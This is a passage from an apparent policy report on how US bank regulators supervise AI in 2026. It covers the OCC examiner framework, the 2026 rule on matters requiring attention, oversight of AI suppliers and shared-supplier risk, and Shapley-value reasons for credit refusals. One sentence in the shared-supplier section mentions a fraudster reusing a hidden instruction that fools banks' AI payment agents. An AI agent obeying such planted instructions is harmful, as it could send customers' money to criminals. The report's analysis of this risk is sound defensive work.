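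The OCC says its framework sets no supervisory expectations and contains no enforceable standards (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). It also does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI. For community banks, examiners should adjust their work to the bank's size, complexity and risk profile.

The OCC also says examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI introduces or changes risks that banks already manage. A payment sent to the wrong person is an operational loss, a discriminatory credit score is a compliance failure, and a score that underestimates defaults creates credit risk. A separate AI category could lead a bank to count the same problem twice, or to hand it to an AI committee with little knowledge of lending.

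For the same reason, banks do not have to define a separate AI risk appetite, a statement of how much AI risk the board is willing to accept. However, Morrison Foerster's summary of the governance component begins with the board and senior management establishing one. The wording is "may," so the two are consistent, but a cautious compliance officer could easily read the suggestion as a hint that the bank should have one.

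Spreading AI across the existing risk categories can make a shared cause harder to see. Suppose one supplier's language model runs a bank's chatbot and payment agent and reads payslips for its loan scores. If an update damages the model, the bank has compliance, credit and operational problems at once, and three departments may each record a moderate one. The OCC partly addresses this by including interdependencies in risk classification and concentrations in internal reporting. But it also says banks do not have to add up their AI risk, so examiners may have to notice the common cause themselves.

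The OCC's own rule on guidance gives banks some protection. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, examiners will not issue matters requiring attention for "non-compliance" with supervisory guidance, and the OCC will not bring enforcement actions on that basis. However, examiners may refer to guidance, including in writing, to give examples of safe and sound conduct. The OCC presents the framework as a resource for examiners, so it is debatable whether it counts as guidance under this rule. That distinction is unlikely to matter much to a bank whose examiner quotes from the framework.

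Many banks will probably treat the framework as a standard anyway, as some small banks did with the 2011 model guidance, which was equally non-binding. An opinion piece in American Banker on the April 2026 guidance uses GAO's 2019 decision to argue that guidance carries supervisory expectations regardless of its label, and that examiners will keep asking their questions. This goes a little beyond GAO, which accepted that the 2011 guidance did not bind banks. But the practical point is sound, because preparing a document that the examiner will probably request is much easier for a bank than explaining why it doesn't exist.

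The framework is harder to turn into a checklist than the 2011 guidance was, because nearly all its suggestions are worded with "may" or "could." Regular updates are also planned, so a bank that copies the framework closely would have to keep revising its own version. Large banks will probably compare their controls with the sixteen components, as their lawyers are already encouraging them to do, and leave out what doesn't fit. A small bank is more likely to buy a consultant's template with all sixteen headings and fill in every one, even for a tool that only drafts newsletters. The OCC could make this less likely by publishing examples of what it considers enough for a small bank with a low-risk tool.

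Keeping the framework private would have avoided the problem but created a worse one, because banks would have had to guess what examiners wanted, and those with former examiners on staff would have had an advantage.

### The state playbook

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state agencies, gave state examiners their own guide in September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC's framework. Pape describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The state guide and the OCC framework therefore both use tiers, and both are optional for examiners. The state guide is easier to apply directly because it includes the questions to ask and the documents to request, which OCC examiners have to derive from their framework's sixteen components.

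The difference suits the banks involved. Most state-supervised banks are small, while national banks hold most of the industry's assets. A prepared list helps an examiner who visits a different small bank every few weeks and may see a serious use of AI only occasionally. It also helps the bank prepare its answers. At a large national bank, where OCC examiners may work all year, a fixed list would soon miss most of what matters. Examiners may also stop when they reach the end of a list, so a bank could produce every document requested about its chatbot without anyone asking whether customers are getting correct answers.

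A national bank answers to the OCC alone for its charter, so it won't face both sets of tiers. A company that sells the same AI tool to national and state banks could well face both through its customers' questions. Many smaller state banks alternate between state and federal examinations, so a bank might answer the playbook's questions about its chatbot one year and meet a federal examiner with a different approach the next.

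### The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and Bowman's case for a lighter touch

The OCC issued the November framework alone, and neither the Federal Reserve nor the FDIC appears to have published a counterpart by early December 2026, though either may have given its examiners internal instructions. According to the June account, examiners had no AI-specific rulebook and were extending their existing tools for model risk, outside suppliers and consumer protection to cover AI.

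In a speech on July 7, 2026, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman argued that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. She also said she was working with regulators in other countries to emphasize innovation in banking, including with AI.

Her position has good practical reasons behind it. Examiners have limited time, and reviewing a tool that summarizes meetings leaves them less time to review a payment agent. Heavy scrutiny of harmless tools may also discourage small banks from using them. Her position fits the OCC's principle that control should depend on consequences, although the OCC focuses more on what high-consequence systems need.

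Bowman's approach depends on correctly identifying which uses are low-risk. Banks usually make that judgment first, and they have an interest in a low rating. If examiners rarely look at systems rated low-risk, a wrong rating may go unnoticed. An examiner could check for this with little effort by picking a few of the lowest-rated systems in the bank's inventory at each examination and reviewing what they can access and who uses their output.

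The standing questions reported in June are compatible with lighter supervision for the same reason. A short conversation about AI at every examination is a quick way to learn which banks need a longer one. This works less well if the bank doesn't know what its employees are using, or if the examiner can't tell a drafting tool from an agent that was recently given permission to send payments.

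## From an examiner's finding to a required correction

When an examiner finds a fault in a bank's AI, the bank may have to correct it by a set date or may be free to ignore it, depending on how the examiner classifies the finding. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC narrowed the range of findings that require a bank to act. The change matters for AI because a faulty system can mislead customers for months without affecting the bank's finances.

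### From advice to penalties

Regulators usually start with a mild measure and move to harsher ones if the bank doesn't respond. The table draws mainly on two OCC manuals for examiners, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) and *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026).

| Step | What the regulator needs | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness in policies, practices, condition or operations | No duty to act |
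| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | An imprudent practice that has caused or could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or a violation of banking law | Must correct the problem |
| Rating downgrade | A judgment on the bank's condition and management | No direct order, but possible higher costs and limits on growth |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually, failure to correct in time an MRA that concerned financial harm | Agrees privately to specific corrections |
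| Cease-and-desist order | An unsafe or unsound practice, a substantive violation of law, or a breach of an earlier order or formal condition | Must comply; a federal court can enforce the order |
| Civil money penalty | For example, a breach of an order, or a reckless unsafe practice that causes more than a minimal loss | Pays a fine |

An observation is only advice. The OCC examiner must put it in writing, state that the bank does not have to act on it, and leave it out of the formal examination report. The examiner may not ask for a plan, track the bank's response, or turn the observation into an MRA merely because the bank ignored it.

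In each MRA, examiners describe a single concern, its cause and likely consequences, what the bank must correct, and who will do it by when. They normally check progress every quarter. The OCC (2026) first published its manual on MRAs in August, so banks can now compare a finding with the instructions the examiner followed.

A rating downgrade can accompany any of the other steps. Regulators rate a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings are confidential and draw on examination results and MRAs, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. The OCC can also consider the facts behind an observation when it sets a rating. For example, if a bank ignores an observation that nobody is responsible for its chatbot, the OCC can't use the observation to order it to appoint someone, but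 it can count the weakness against the bank's management rating. In May 2026 regulators proposed tying ratings more closely to financial condition, which would reduce the pressure on banks to fix such weaknesses.

A cease-and-desist order is much more serious than a memorandum of understanding. The order is generally public, and willfully violating it is grounds for closing the bank. Violating a memorandum is not in itself a legal basis for an order. The statute sets a maximum penalty of $25,000 a day, before inflation adjustments, for reckless unsafe practices, and higher maximums for knowing misconduct that causes substantial losses. The OCC can skip steps when it has legal grounds, and it moves faster against large or complex banks.

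### What the 2026 rule requires

The OCC (2026) and FDIC adopted their joint rule on August 27, 2026. It took effect on November 2, two days before the OCC introduced its AI framework for examiners. Congress has never defined "unsafe or unsound practice," although regulators base much of their enforcement on the term. Some courts had relied on a description that a federal banking official gave Congress in 1966, which referred to the "possible consequences" of imprudent conduct.

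Under the rule, an unsafe or unsound practice must be "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation." It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, be "likely" to do so. A likely material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which protects depositors when a bank fails, also meets this second requirement.

An MRA requires a lower probability of harm. The examiner must show that the imprudent practice "could reasonably be expected to, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions," cause the same kinds of harm. The examiner can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, without showing harm to the bank's finances.

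The agencies define financial harm as losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Damage to a bank's reputation doesn't count unless it affects the bank's financial condition. The agencies refused to put numbers on "likely" or "material," arguing that precise figures would rest on guesswork. They will treat smaller harms as material at larger and riskier banks, where examiners may also look at a single business line instead of the whole bank.

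At the FDIC, MRAs replace findings formerly called Matters Requiring Board Attention, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but has comparable standards in guidance, according to a law firm alert, Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The Fed's current policy is an April 21, 2026 staff memo, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, by its director of supervision and an acting deputy (Guynn and Williams, 2026). To issue an MRA based on safety and soundness, Fed staff must find that a deficiency has caused significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank didn't fix it in time. Enforcement against an unsafe practice requires "abnormal" harm or an abnormal probability of harm, and the memo defines "abnormal" as substantially higher than significant.

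The Fed can change its memo more easily than the OCC and FDIC can change a rule, and its vice chair for supervision can grant exceptions. If a bank finds a problem first and promptly starts a reasonable repair, Fed staff will normally make an observation instead of issuing a stricter MRA.

### A chatbot that misstates fees

Suppose the $50 billion national bank's customer-service agent answers 100,000 questions about fees each month and gets 2% of them wrong. The bank never properly tested the agent on fees. Neither the bank nor its customers have suffered a measurable loss so far.

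Under the old practice, an OCC examiner could probably have required a correction for the weak testing alone. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2023) allowed officials to act on "deficient practices," a broader category that included unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC had also issued MRAs over operational deficiencies. In February 2026, before the rule was final, it told bank chief executives that it was reviewing its outstanding MRAs with a focus on material financial harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026).

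The same examiner would now struggle to show material financial harm. Even if each of the 2,000 wrong answers a month led to a $35 refund, the bank would pay $840,000 a year. A bank of this size might earn $500 million a year, so that is less than 0.2% of its profit. Examiners can look at individual business lines at larger banks, but the agencies say they won't assess harm to narrow products that are immaterial to the bank overall.

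The examiner's better argument is that the answers broke the law. The agencies intend to issue MRAs for violations of law only when they are "substantive", which includes violations that are widespread or repeated and those with more than a minimal effect on customers. That effect need not be financial. The OCC's *Violations of Laws or Regulations* (2026), a proposal issued with the rule, would make this limit binding on the OCC. Under the proposal, small refunds owed to many customers could make a violation substantive. If the wrong answers are illegal, 2,000 of them a month would be hard to treat as isolated.

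The most obvious law the bank might have broken is the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on deceptive practices, but the OCC and FDIC will not issue MRAs for violations of federal consumer financial law at insured banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The CFPB is responsible for that law at this bank. The OCC might instead use the older ban on deceptive practices in the Federal Trade Commission Act, which falls outside the legal definition of federal consumer financial law. It would have to show that the answers were likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, but not that anyone had lost money. At a national bank with $8 billion in assets, the OCC could rely on either ban.

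The OCC can also issue a notice of deficiency under its safety and soundness standards. The notice requires the bank to submit a plan, and the OCC can issue a formal order if the bank doesn't submit or follow one. According to the OCC's manual, a notice may suit a large or complex bank with serious control failings that don't meet the MRA standard. A bank might receive a notice for giving customers access to many untested AI systems, but probably not for one unreliable chatbot.

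If none of these grounds applies, the examiner can only make an observation and can't require the bank to fix the chatbot. The bank may well fix it anyway, since wrong answers annoy customers.

If the OCC finds a substantive violation and issues an MRA, it could order a lookback, in which the bank searches old conversations for customers it misinformed. The OCC would have to reasonably expect the problem to be systemic or to involve substantial harm to consumers, and a senior official would have to approve the search. Once the OCC confirms that the repair works, examiners must close the MRA without waiting to see whether the repair lasts. If the chatbot runs on a supplier's model, an update the following month could bring the errors back, and the examiner would then have to detect them again and issue a new MRA.

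### The dispute over AI and cyber risk

FDIC chairman Travis Hill defended the rule in October 2026, saying it was meant to focus oversight, not weaken it, according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*. In a Federal Reserve statement (2025), Michelle Bowman had made a similar case for the first version of the Fed's principles, saying they were about "sharpening" supervisors' focus.

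MRAs are expensive to resolve, and they take up directors' time. The OCC expects to issue fewer of them and estimates that banks will save more than $100 million a year. A board with 30 findings about paperwork may also give too little attention to a problem that could make the bank fail. The agencies point to Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, and argue that an examiner applying the new test in 2022 could have issued an MRA over a bank's exposure to rising interest rates, because the rise was reasonably foreseeable. This is a fair answer for interest rates, which affect a bank's finances directly, but it is less reassuring about AI, where the early signs of trouble are often poor testing or careless access controls.

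Later in October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism. The senator warned that these limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Some commenters on the draft rule had similarly argued that weak procedures are an early warning and that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often be too late. The agencies replied that their experience didn't support treating procedures as a leading indicator, but gave no figures. The OCC concedes that the narrower MRA standard could delay the discovery of risks, though it considers this unlikely.

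The rule does allow action on cybersecurity. The agencies mention outdated operating systems and slow installation of security updates as weaknesses that other controls may not readily offset. AI could make these findings easier to justify. If attackers use AI to exploit a known flaw within days instead of months, a bank that takes six weeks to install updates is more likely to suffer a serious loss.

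The senator's objection is stronger for rare but severe events. Suppose a weakness in the bank's payment agent gives attackers a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, about a fifth of the capital a $50 billion bank might hold. An examiner could probably justify an MRA, because a reasonably foreseeable outcome need not be the most likely one. But if the bank did nothing, the OCC would struggle to prove that material harm was "likely," and failing to correct an MRA is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. Over ten years the chance of the loss rises to 18%, and the agencies do not specify the period over which to judge likelihood, so lawyers could dispute which period applies.

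The OCC could use a notice of deficiency here too. Its manual mentions serious, systemic or repeated failings in technology or information security that are unlikely to cause material financial harm. But a notice is an enforcement action, so examiners must consult the agency's lawyers before recommending one, and the OCC generally prefers to try ordinary supervision first. The Fed's memo tells staff to refer a material risk to their managers if existing tools don't adequately address it, but doesn't say what the managers should do.

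Campbell reported in September that Bowman has argued that bank boards and managers should act to prevent cyber incidents, while supervisors should tailor their oversight to a bank's size and complexity. Good boards will act without an examiner's order, so the dispute is mainly about how soon an examiner can compel boards that don't.

### When guidance can't support a finding

To issue an MRA, an examiner has to identify either a violation of law, or an imprudent practice and the financial harm it could cause. Departing from the model guidance or the OCC's AI framework is not enough, and under the rule even a departure from the agencies' formal safety and soundness guidelines doesn't count as a violation of law.

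Showing imprudence is harder for new technology. The agencies declined to list the "generally accepted standards of prudent operation," although some commenters asked for clarification about emerging risks and novel activities. They also agreed that banks don't have to match the best practices of their peers. For a credit score, an examiner can point to 15 years of common practice under the 2011 guidance. Banks have had little time to develop common practice for AI agents, so an examiner would have difficulty showing that a bank was imprudent to launch one after 300 clean tests. Some failings, such as having no way to stop wrong payments, are easier to judge.

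Examiners will therefore need more evidence about results. A finding that a bank did not validate its chatbot may support only an observation, while a finding that the chatbot misstated fees to 2,000 customers the previous month could start a legal case. To establish the misstatements, an examiner needs conversation logs and someone to check a sample of the answers. Poor logs make the case harder to prove, which gives banks an incentive to keep poor logs.

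Comparing several banks would help examiners learn which precautions for AI agents have become generally accepted. The OCC did something similar when it reviewed AI at seven large banks. But Guynn and Williams have told the Fed's supervisors of large banks to stop such comparisons unless a senior official decides the benefits outweigh the costs.

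## AI bought from outside suppliers

Most financial firms buy or rent AI instead of building it. A bank's chatbot, for example, might come from a software vendor that rents a language model from a developer, which runs the model on a cloud company's computers. The bank has a contract only with the vendor, but it must answer to customers and regulators for what the chatbot tells people. An examiner who asks the bank for evidence about the chatbot may find that another company holds most of it.

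The main federal guidance on such arrangements is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC issued jointly in June 2023. It covers any business arrangement with another company, so it applies to generative and agentic AI bought from suppliers even though the 2026 model guidance excludes those systems. The agencies proposed a shorter replacement in September 2026. They later extended the comment period to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 text was still in place in early December.

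### Five stages and a general-purpose model

The agencies divide a relationship with a supplier into five stages: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. They expect more effort from the bank when the supplier supports a critical activity, such as one that significantly affects customers or could expose the bank to significant risk if the supplier failed. All five stages are harder with a general-purpose model, which a developer sells for a wide range of tasks.

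During planning, the bank decides what it wants from the supplier, weighs costs against risks and prepares a fallback. This assumes that the bank knows in advance how it will use the AI. But employees who get a language model for drafting memos may soon use it to answer customers. Sometimes there is no planning stage because a supplier adds AI to software that the bank bought years earlier.

Due diligence is the bank's investigation of a supplier before signing a contract. The agencies suggest fourteen subjects to investigate, including the supplier's finances, security and reliance on subcontractors. Auditors' reports on a supplier's controls can cover many of them, but proof that a developer restricts access to its servers doesn't show how often its model gets overdraft fees wrong.

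Developers rarely disclose all the data they trained a model on, which can make test results misleading. Suppose a bank tests a model on 500 questions, 200 of which come from a published set that was also in the training data. If the model gets 99% of those right but only 85% of the other 300, its overall score is 90.6%, which overstates how well it would answer customers' new questions. The bank can avoid this by writing its own questions and keeping them private, but it will still struggle to find a bias that shows up only in rare cases.

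The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), written with three other industry groups after a roundtable of banks, technology companies and officials, argues that many AI systems are too opaque for even cooperative suppliers to provide all the development information that banks are supposed to collect. The groups say some examiners ask for documents that don't exist. The 2023 guidance is more flexible, allowing a bank to record what it couldn't find out, look for other evidence, add controls or choose another supplier.

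The agencies suggest that banks negotiate the right to audit the supplier and to be told about significant changes in its business. Their examples of changes include mergers, new subcontractors and the departure of key staff, but not new versions of the software. A bank that copied the list into its contract might not be told when the supplier changed the model behind its chatbot.

Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the supplier. A quarterly report is enough for a product that changes once a year, but developers update AI models far more often, sometimes without notice. The bank can check for changes itself, for example by sending the chatbot 200 questions a day, drawn at random from a large private set with known answers. At the usual error rate of 2%, it would expect four wrong answers a day. An alarm set to go off at nine or more would do so by chance on about one day in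 50. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the alarm would have a 67% chance of going off on the first day and an 89% chance of going off within two days, though some customers would already have received worse answers by then.

When the contract ends, the supplier should return or destroy the bank's data. It can easily delete a file, but if it has trained a model on that file, removing what the model learned may require retraining the model. The bank also has to test the replacement from the beginning.

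Subcontractors complicate this. In the chatbot example, the developer has the most influence over the answers but is the vendor's subcontractor. The industry groups want the agencies to confirm that a bank only has to oversee the companies it contracts with and check how well those companies manage their own suppliers. This is reasonable for most of a long supply chain, since a bank may have no legal right even to read the contracts further down. But for AI, the bank would be relying on the vendor to judge a developer that may be many times the vendor's size.

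### What a contract can and can't cure

| Weakness | What a contract can provide | What it can't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed training data | A ban on training with the bank's data; compensation if someone sues over copyright | Knowledge of everything the model learned from |
| Unannounced updates | A fixed version, advance notice and time to test the next version | A version that the developer supports forever |
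| Limited audit rights | Independent audit reports, conversation logs and access for regulators | A full explanation of an answer that the developer can't explain either |
| Subcontractors | Notice of changes, a right to object and liability for a subcontractor's mistakes | Direct control over the subcontractor |
| Outages | Promised recovery times, penalties and help with moving to another supplier | Spare capacity elsewhere if many banks move at once |
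| Harm to customers | Reimbursement of some of the bank's losses | A transfer of the bank's legal duties |

Reimbursement usually has a limit. If the vendor's liability is limited to the $300,000 the bank pays it in a year, and the chatbot's wrong answers about fees cost the bank $840,000 in refunds, the bank bears the remaining $540,000. The agencies advise banks to check whether such limits are in proportion to their possible losses.

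The middle column also applies only if the supplier agrees. A $50 billion bank might persuade a software vendor to give 60 days' notice of a new model, while a $500 million bank will probably have to accept the standard terms. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) describes how a small bank without negotiating power can become dependent on its main technology supplier. As one remedy, the 2023 guidance mentions that several banks could negotiate together. Otherwise a bank can refuse the product, or use it only where it could tolerate a failure.

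### The proposed replacement

The September proposal would replace the five stages with four looser components: identifying risks, overseeing them proportionately, deciding which to accept, and governance. It would also relax the expectation that banks keep a complete inventory of suppliers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies acknowledge that banks have read the 2023 text as discouraging work with newer companies. They would let a bank decide that a supplier's other strengths make up for a short history or a refusal to allow visits, which should help young AI companies.

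The proposal drops the category of critical activities and would direct closer oversight to "higher-risk" relationships, meaning those that, if disrupted, could cause a non-trivial violation of law or material financial harm. A significant effect on customers would no longer be enough by itself to qualify a relationship for closer oversight. Because "disrupted" describes an outage better than a wrong answer, the definition, read literally, might not cover a chatbot that keeps running but misstates fees.

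The agencies would also cut the lists of points for banks to consider in contracts and monitoring. Four months earlier, the industry groups had asked them to keep this detail. Banks told the roundtable that when suppliers, including AI companies, resist giving them information, they show them the guidance. The groups also complained that examiners use the same guidance as a checklist, so they want it to be firm enough to use with suppliers while leaving banks some flexibility. They still have a good point about leverage, because a small bank can't credibly threaten to leave a supplier it can't replace.

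A shared certificate could make up for some of the lost leverage. The FDIC wants to create an independent standards body to help certify whether suppliers meet federal guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Thousands of banks could then rely on one careful check. A certificate for an AI model would have to specify the version it covered, and each bank would still need to test the model on questions about its own products.

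### Regulators' direct powers over suppliers

Bank regulators have traditionally held banks responsible for overseeing their suppliers, as Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) notes. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets a bank's federal regulator examine certain services that another company performs for the bank, "by contract or otherwise," as if the bank performed them on its own premises. An examiner could ask how the supplier tests updates or which of its employees can see customers' data. The agencies say they may also take enforcement action over a supplier's own legal violations or unsafe practices.

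It is less clear which AI companies the act covers. It lists services such as posting interest and preparing statements, along with other clerical, accounting, statistical "or similar functions." A model that reads payslips fits this list fairly well. It is harder to tell whether a general-purpose model that a vendor has built into a chatbot does. The words "or otherwise" might help regulators apply the act to a developer that has no contract with the bank, but the developer could dispute that reading.

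The industry groups also think the act's scope is unclear. They add that regulators' examiners are already stretched, and that large technology companies are complicated to examine under a framework built for banks. They want regulators to announce that they are prepared to use the act against suppliers that repeatedly refuse banks' reasonable requests, and to consider letting banks report refusals. They don't recommend relying on the act immediately. Their proposal would require few resources, and there are only a handful of large cloud companies and model developers to examine. But it would also move work from the groups' members to the government, and suppliers would take the threat less seriously if regulators never carried it out.

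In November 2025 the OCC (2025) asked for comments on community banks' dealings with core service providers, the companies that run their account and payment systems. Covington thought the request might reflect an interest in regulating these companies more directly. According to the law firm Nutter (2026), the banking agencies acknowledged in September 2026 that a few large core providers hold much of the market, which limits small banks' ability to negotiate and obtain information. The agencies' statement concerns core systems, but many small banks will probably get AI as a feature of those systems.

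Credit unions lack this protection. Congress gave the NCUA a temporary power to examine their suppliers before the year 2000 computer changeover, and let it lapse at the end of 2001. GAO has since asked Congress twice to consider restoring it. If one company sells the same loan-scoring model to a bank and a credit union, the bank's regulator may be able to examine the company's work, while the NCUA can only question the credit union or ask the company to cooperate. The NCUA has joined the September proposal, so credit unions would get the same advice as banks on managing suppliers, but the NCUA would still lack the power to examine those suppliers itself. Credit unions would ultimately pay for new examinations because they fund the NCUA. But they are often small, so they are among the institutions least able to investigate an AI company on their own.

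### Brokers keep the responsibility

FINRA takes the same view of responsibility as the bank regulators. In Regulatory Notice 21-29, issued in August 2021, it reminded broker-dealers that they may outsource a task but remain responsible for complying with securities law and FINRA's rules. A firm's supervisory system must cover the outsourced work, which means checking a supplier before hiring it and monitoring the results afterwards.

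A brokerage might rent an AI tool that flags suspicious messages in its employees' email. If the tool flags 40 messages a day before an update and five a day afterwards, the firm needs to notice and find out why. The employees may have become more careful, or the tool may have stopped recognizing misconduct. FINRA could discipline the brokerage for failing to supervise, but it has no jurisdiction over the software company, because it oversees only member firms and people associated with them. FINRA therefore depends on the firm's contract for information about the tool, whereas a bank regulator might be able to go to the supplier.

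### When many firms share a supplier

A firm can manage its own supplier well and still suffer because so many others use the same one. The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors write that nearly all financial institutions depend on a few cloud companies and an emerging group of model developers, because hardly anyone else can afford to compete. They give no figures, and US regulators don't appear to have published any for 2025 or 2026. The nearest official measurement is a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The top three suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. These shares count how often firms named a supplier, so they don't measure how much work would stop if one failed.

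When banks share an AI supplier, their systems can fail at the same time. If 4,000 banks with different suppliers each lost their payment agent for one day a year, and the failures were independent, about 11 banks would be affected on an average day. If they all shared one supplier, the average would be the same, but all 4,000 would lose their agents on the same day, and businesses expecting money from several banks would receive none of it. Shared weaknesses also help criminals, because a fraudster who finds a hidden instruction that fools one bank's agent can try it on every bank that uses the same model.

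A backup supplier works well for one bank, but it may not have enough computing capacity if a thousand banks switch to it within an hour. The backup could also fail along with the original if both vendors rent the same model or use the same cloud company. A bank can ask its vendors about this and write the answer into their contracts, but it can't make other banks choose different suppliers. The industry groups recommend judging banks on their "circuit breakers," meaning controls that detect a failure, isolate the system and switch to another supplier or to manual work. Manual work is slow, but it doesn't depend on another AI company having spare capacity.

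### Small banks and the June 2026 order

Small banks also worry about not getting the newest models. In the spring of 2026, large banks got an early look at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws faster than human experts. Community bankers feared that attackers would use such a model before the banks could defend themselves. In June, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to help community banks and others get cybersecurity tools, including the most advanced models, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*.

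The order also instructs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary participation from AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse could matter more to a small bank than access to a model. A bank that discovered a flaw in its core system would usually have to wait for the supplier to repair it, and the supplier is more likely to hurry when the Treasury is coordinating the work than when one small customer complains.

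Access to the models gives a bank no new right to learn how developers trained them. The order asks developers to let the government review major new models 30 days before release, but the review focuses on national security, so a model could pass and still misstate overdraft fees. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, who otherwise praised the order, warned that the voluntary review could become a gatekeeper in practice and favor established companies. Banks would then have even fewer developers to choose from.

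## Lending decisions: discrimination and reasons for refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, lenders must not discriminate and must give refused applicants the specific main reasons. These two main duties are connected. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) describes refusal notices as a tool for detecting discrimination and a way for applicants to learn what to improve or which mistakes to dispute.

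Since 2025 the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how lenders' duty to give reasons for refusing credit applies to AI, though it has left the duty itself in place. It has also narrowed Regulation B's ban on discrimination to cover only intentional discrimination.

### What a refusal notice must contain

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to write that the applicant missed the passing score or did not meet the lender's internal policy.

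The CFPB's official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason. It must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how the factor counted, so the notice can simply say "length of residence". The CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

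Some of this commentary suits AI well. If a model's result is inconclusive and a loan officer then refuses the application, the bank must draw its reasons from both the model and the officer's review. The bank also can't just copy the key factors that accompany a credit bureau's score into its refusal notice, because those factors explain the score and not the bank's decision.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) interprets these requirements to mean that notices must be faithful to the model that made the decision. A bank that asked a language model to write a plausible explanation for each refusal could easily fail this test, because a plausible explanation may not describe what lowered the score.

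### One applicant, two correct answers

Even with a simple scorecard, the main reason for refusing an applicant depends on whom the lender compares them with. In its commentary, the CFPB accepts comparison with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the passing mark. It also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

A lender might calculate a score as 2A + 3B, where A measures the length of a person's credit history and B measures spare income. A refused applicant with 10 for each would score 50.

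| Comparison group | Average A | Average B | Points lost on A | Points lost on B | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20 | 15 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 3 × 5 = 15 | Credit history |
| Barely approved applicants | 13 | 14 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Spare income |

Both answers are accurate. The comparison with all applicants shows where this person is furthest from typical, while the other shows what separates the person from approval. The second is usually more useful to someone who wants to reapply.

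A lender can avoid the problem by listing both factors when there are only two, but with 300 factors and room for about four reasons, the choice of comparison group can determine which factors the applicant hears about. That choice also gives the lender some freedom to give the less embarrassing reason. The lender can guard against this by choosing its method in advance and using it for every applicant.

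### When factors have no points of their own

The commentary assumes that each factor has its own score. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Suppose the lender's new model adds a bonus of 10 points if A and B are both at least 12. The refused applicant still scores 50, but a barely approved applicant with 13 and 14 now scores 78. (The passing mark has gone up too.)

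To explain the 28-point difference, the lender could start with the approved applicant's file and swap in the refused applicant's values one at a time. Swapping credit history first lowers the score by 16 points, 6 for credit history itself and 10 for the lost bonus. Swapping spare income then lowers it by another 12, so credit history looks like the main reason. If the lender swaps spare income first, the score falls by 22 points and then by only 6 for credit history, so spare income now looks like the main reason.

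Attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs. One of the best known, the Shapley value, comes from game theory and averages each input's effect over every possible order of swapping the inputs. Here it assigns 11 points to A and 17 to B, which add up to the full 28.

This deals with the order but not the comparison group. Compared with the average of all applicants, who would also get the bonus, the Shapley values are 25 for A and 20 for B, so credit history is again the main reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses Shapley values to find refusal reasons in models built from many small decision trees. It likewise notes that the method doesn't determine which approved applicants to use as references.

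The lender must also decide what counts as one factor. That paper sorts related variables into six groups and swaps all the variables in a group together, which takes 64 runs of the model per reference applicant. Doing the same for 30 separate variables would take more than a billion runs, although some kinds of model allow shortcuts. Grouping also avoids some impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years of credit history. But the value for a group generally differs from the sum of the values for its members, so two lenders with identical models could give the same applicant different reasons if they grouped the variables differently.

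Lenders can therefore use attribution to choose reasons for refusal in a consistent, checkable way. This is better than guessing, but it doesn't produce a single correct list of reasons.

### The withdrawn circulars on AI refusals

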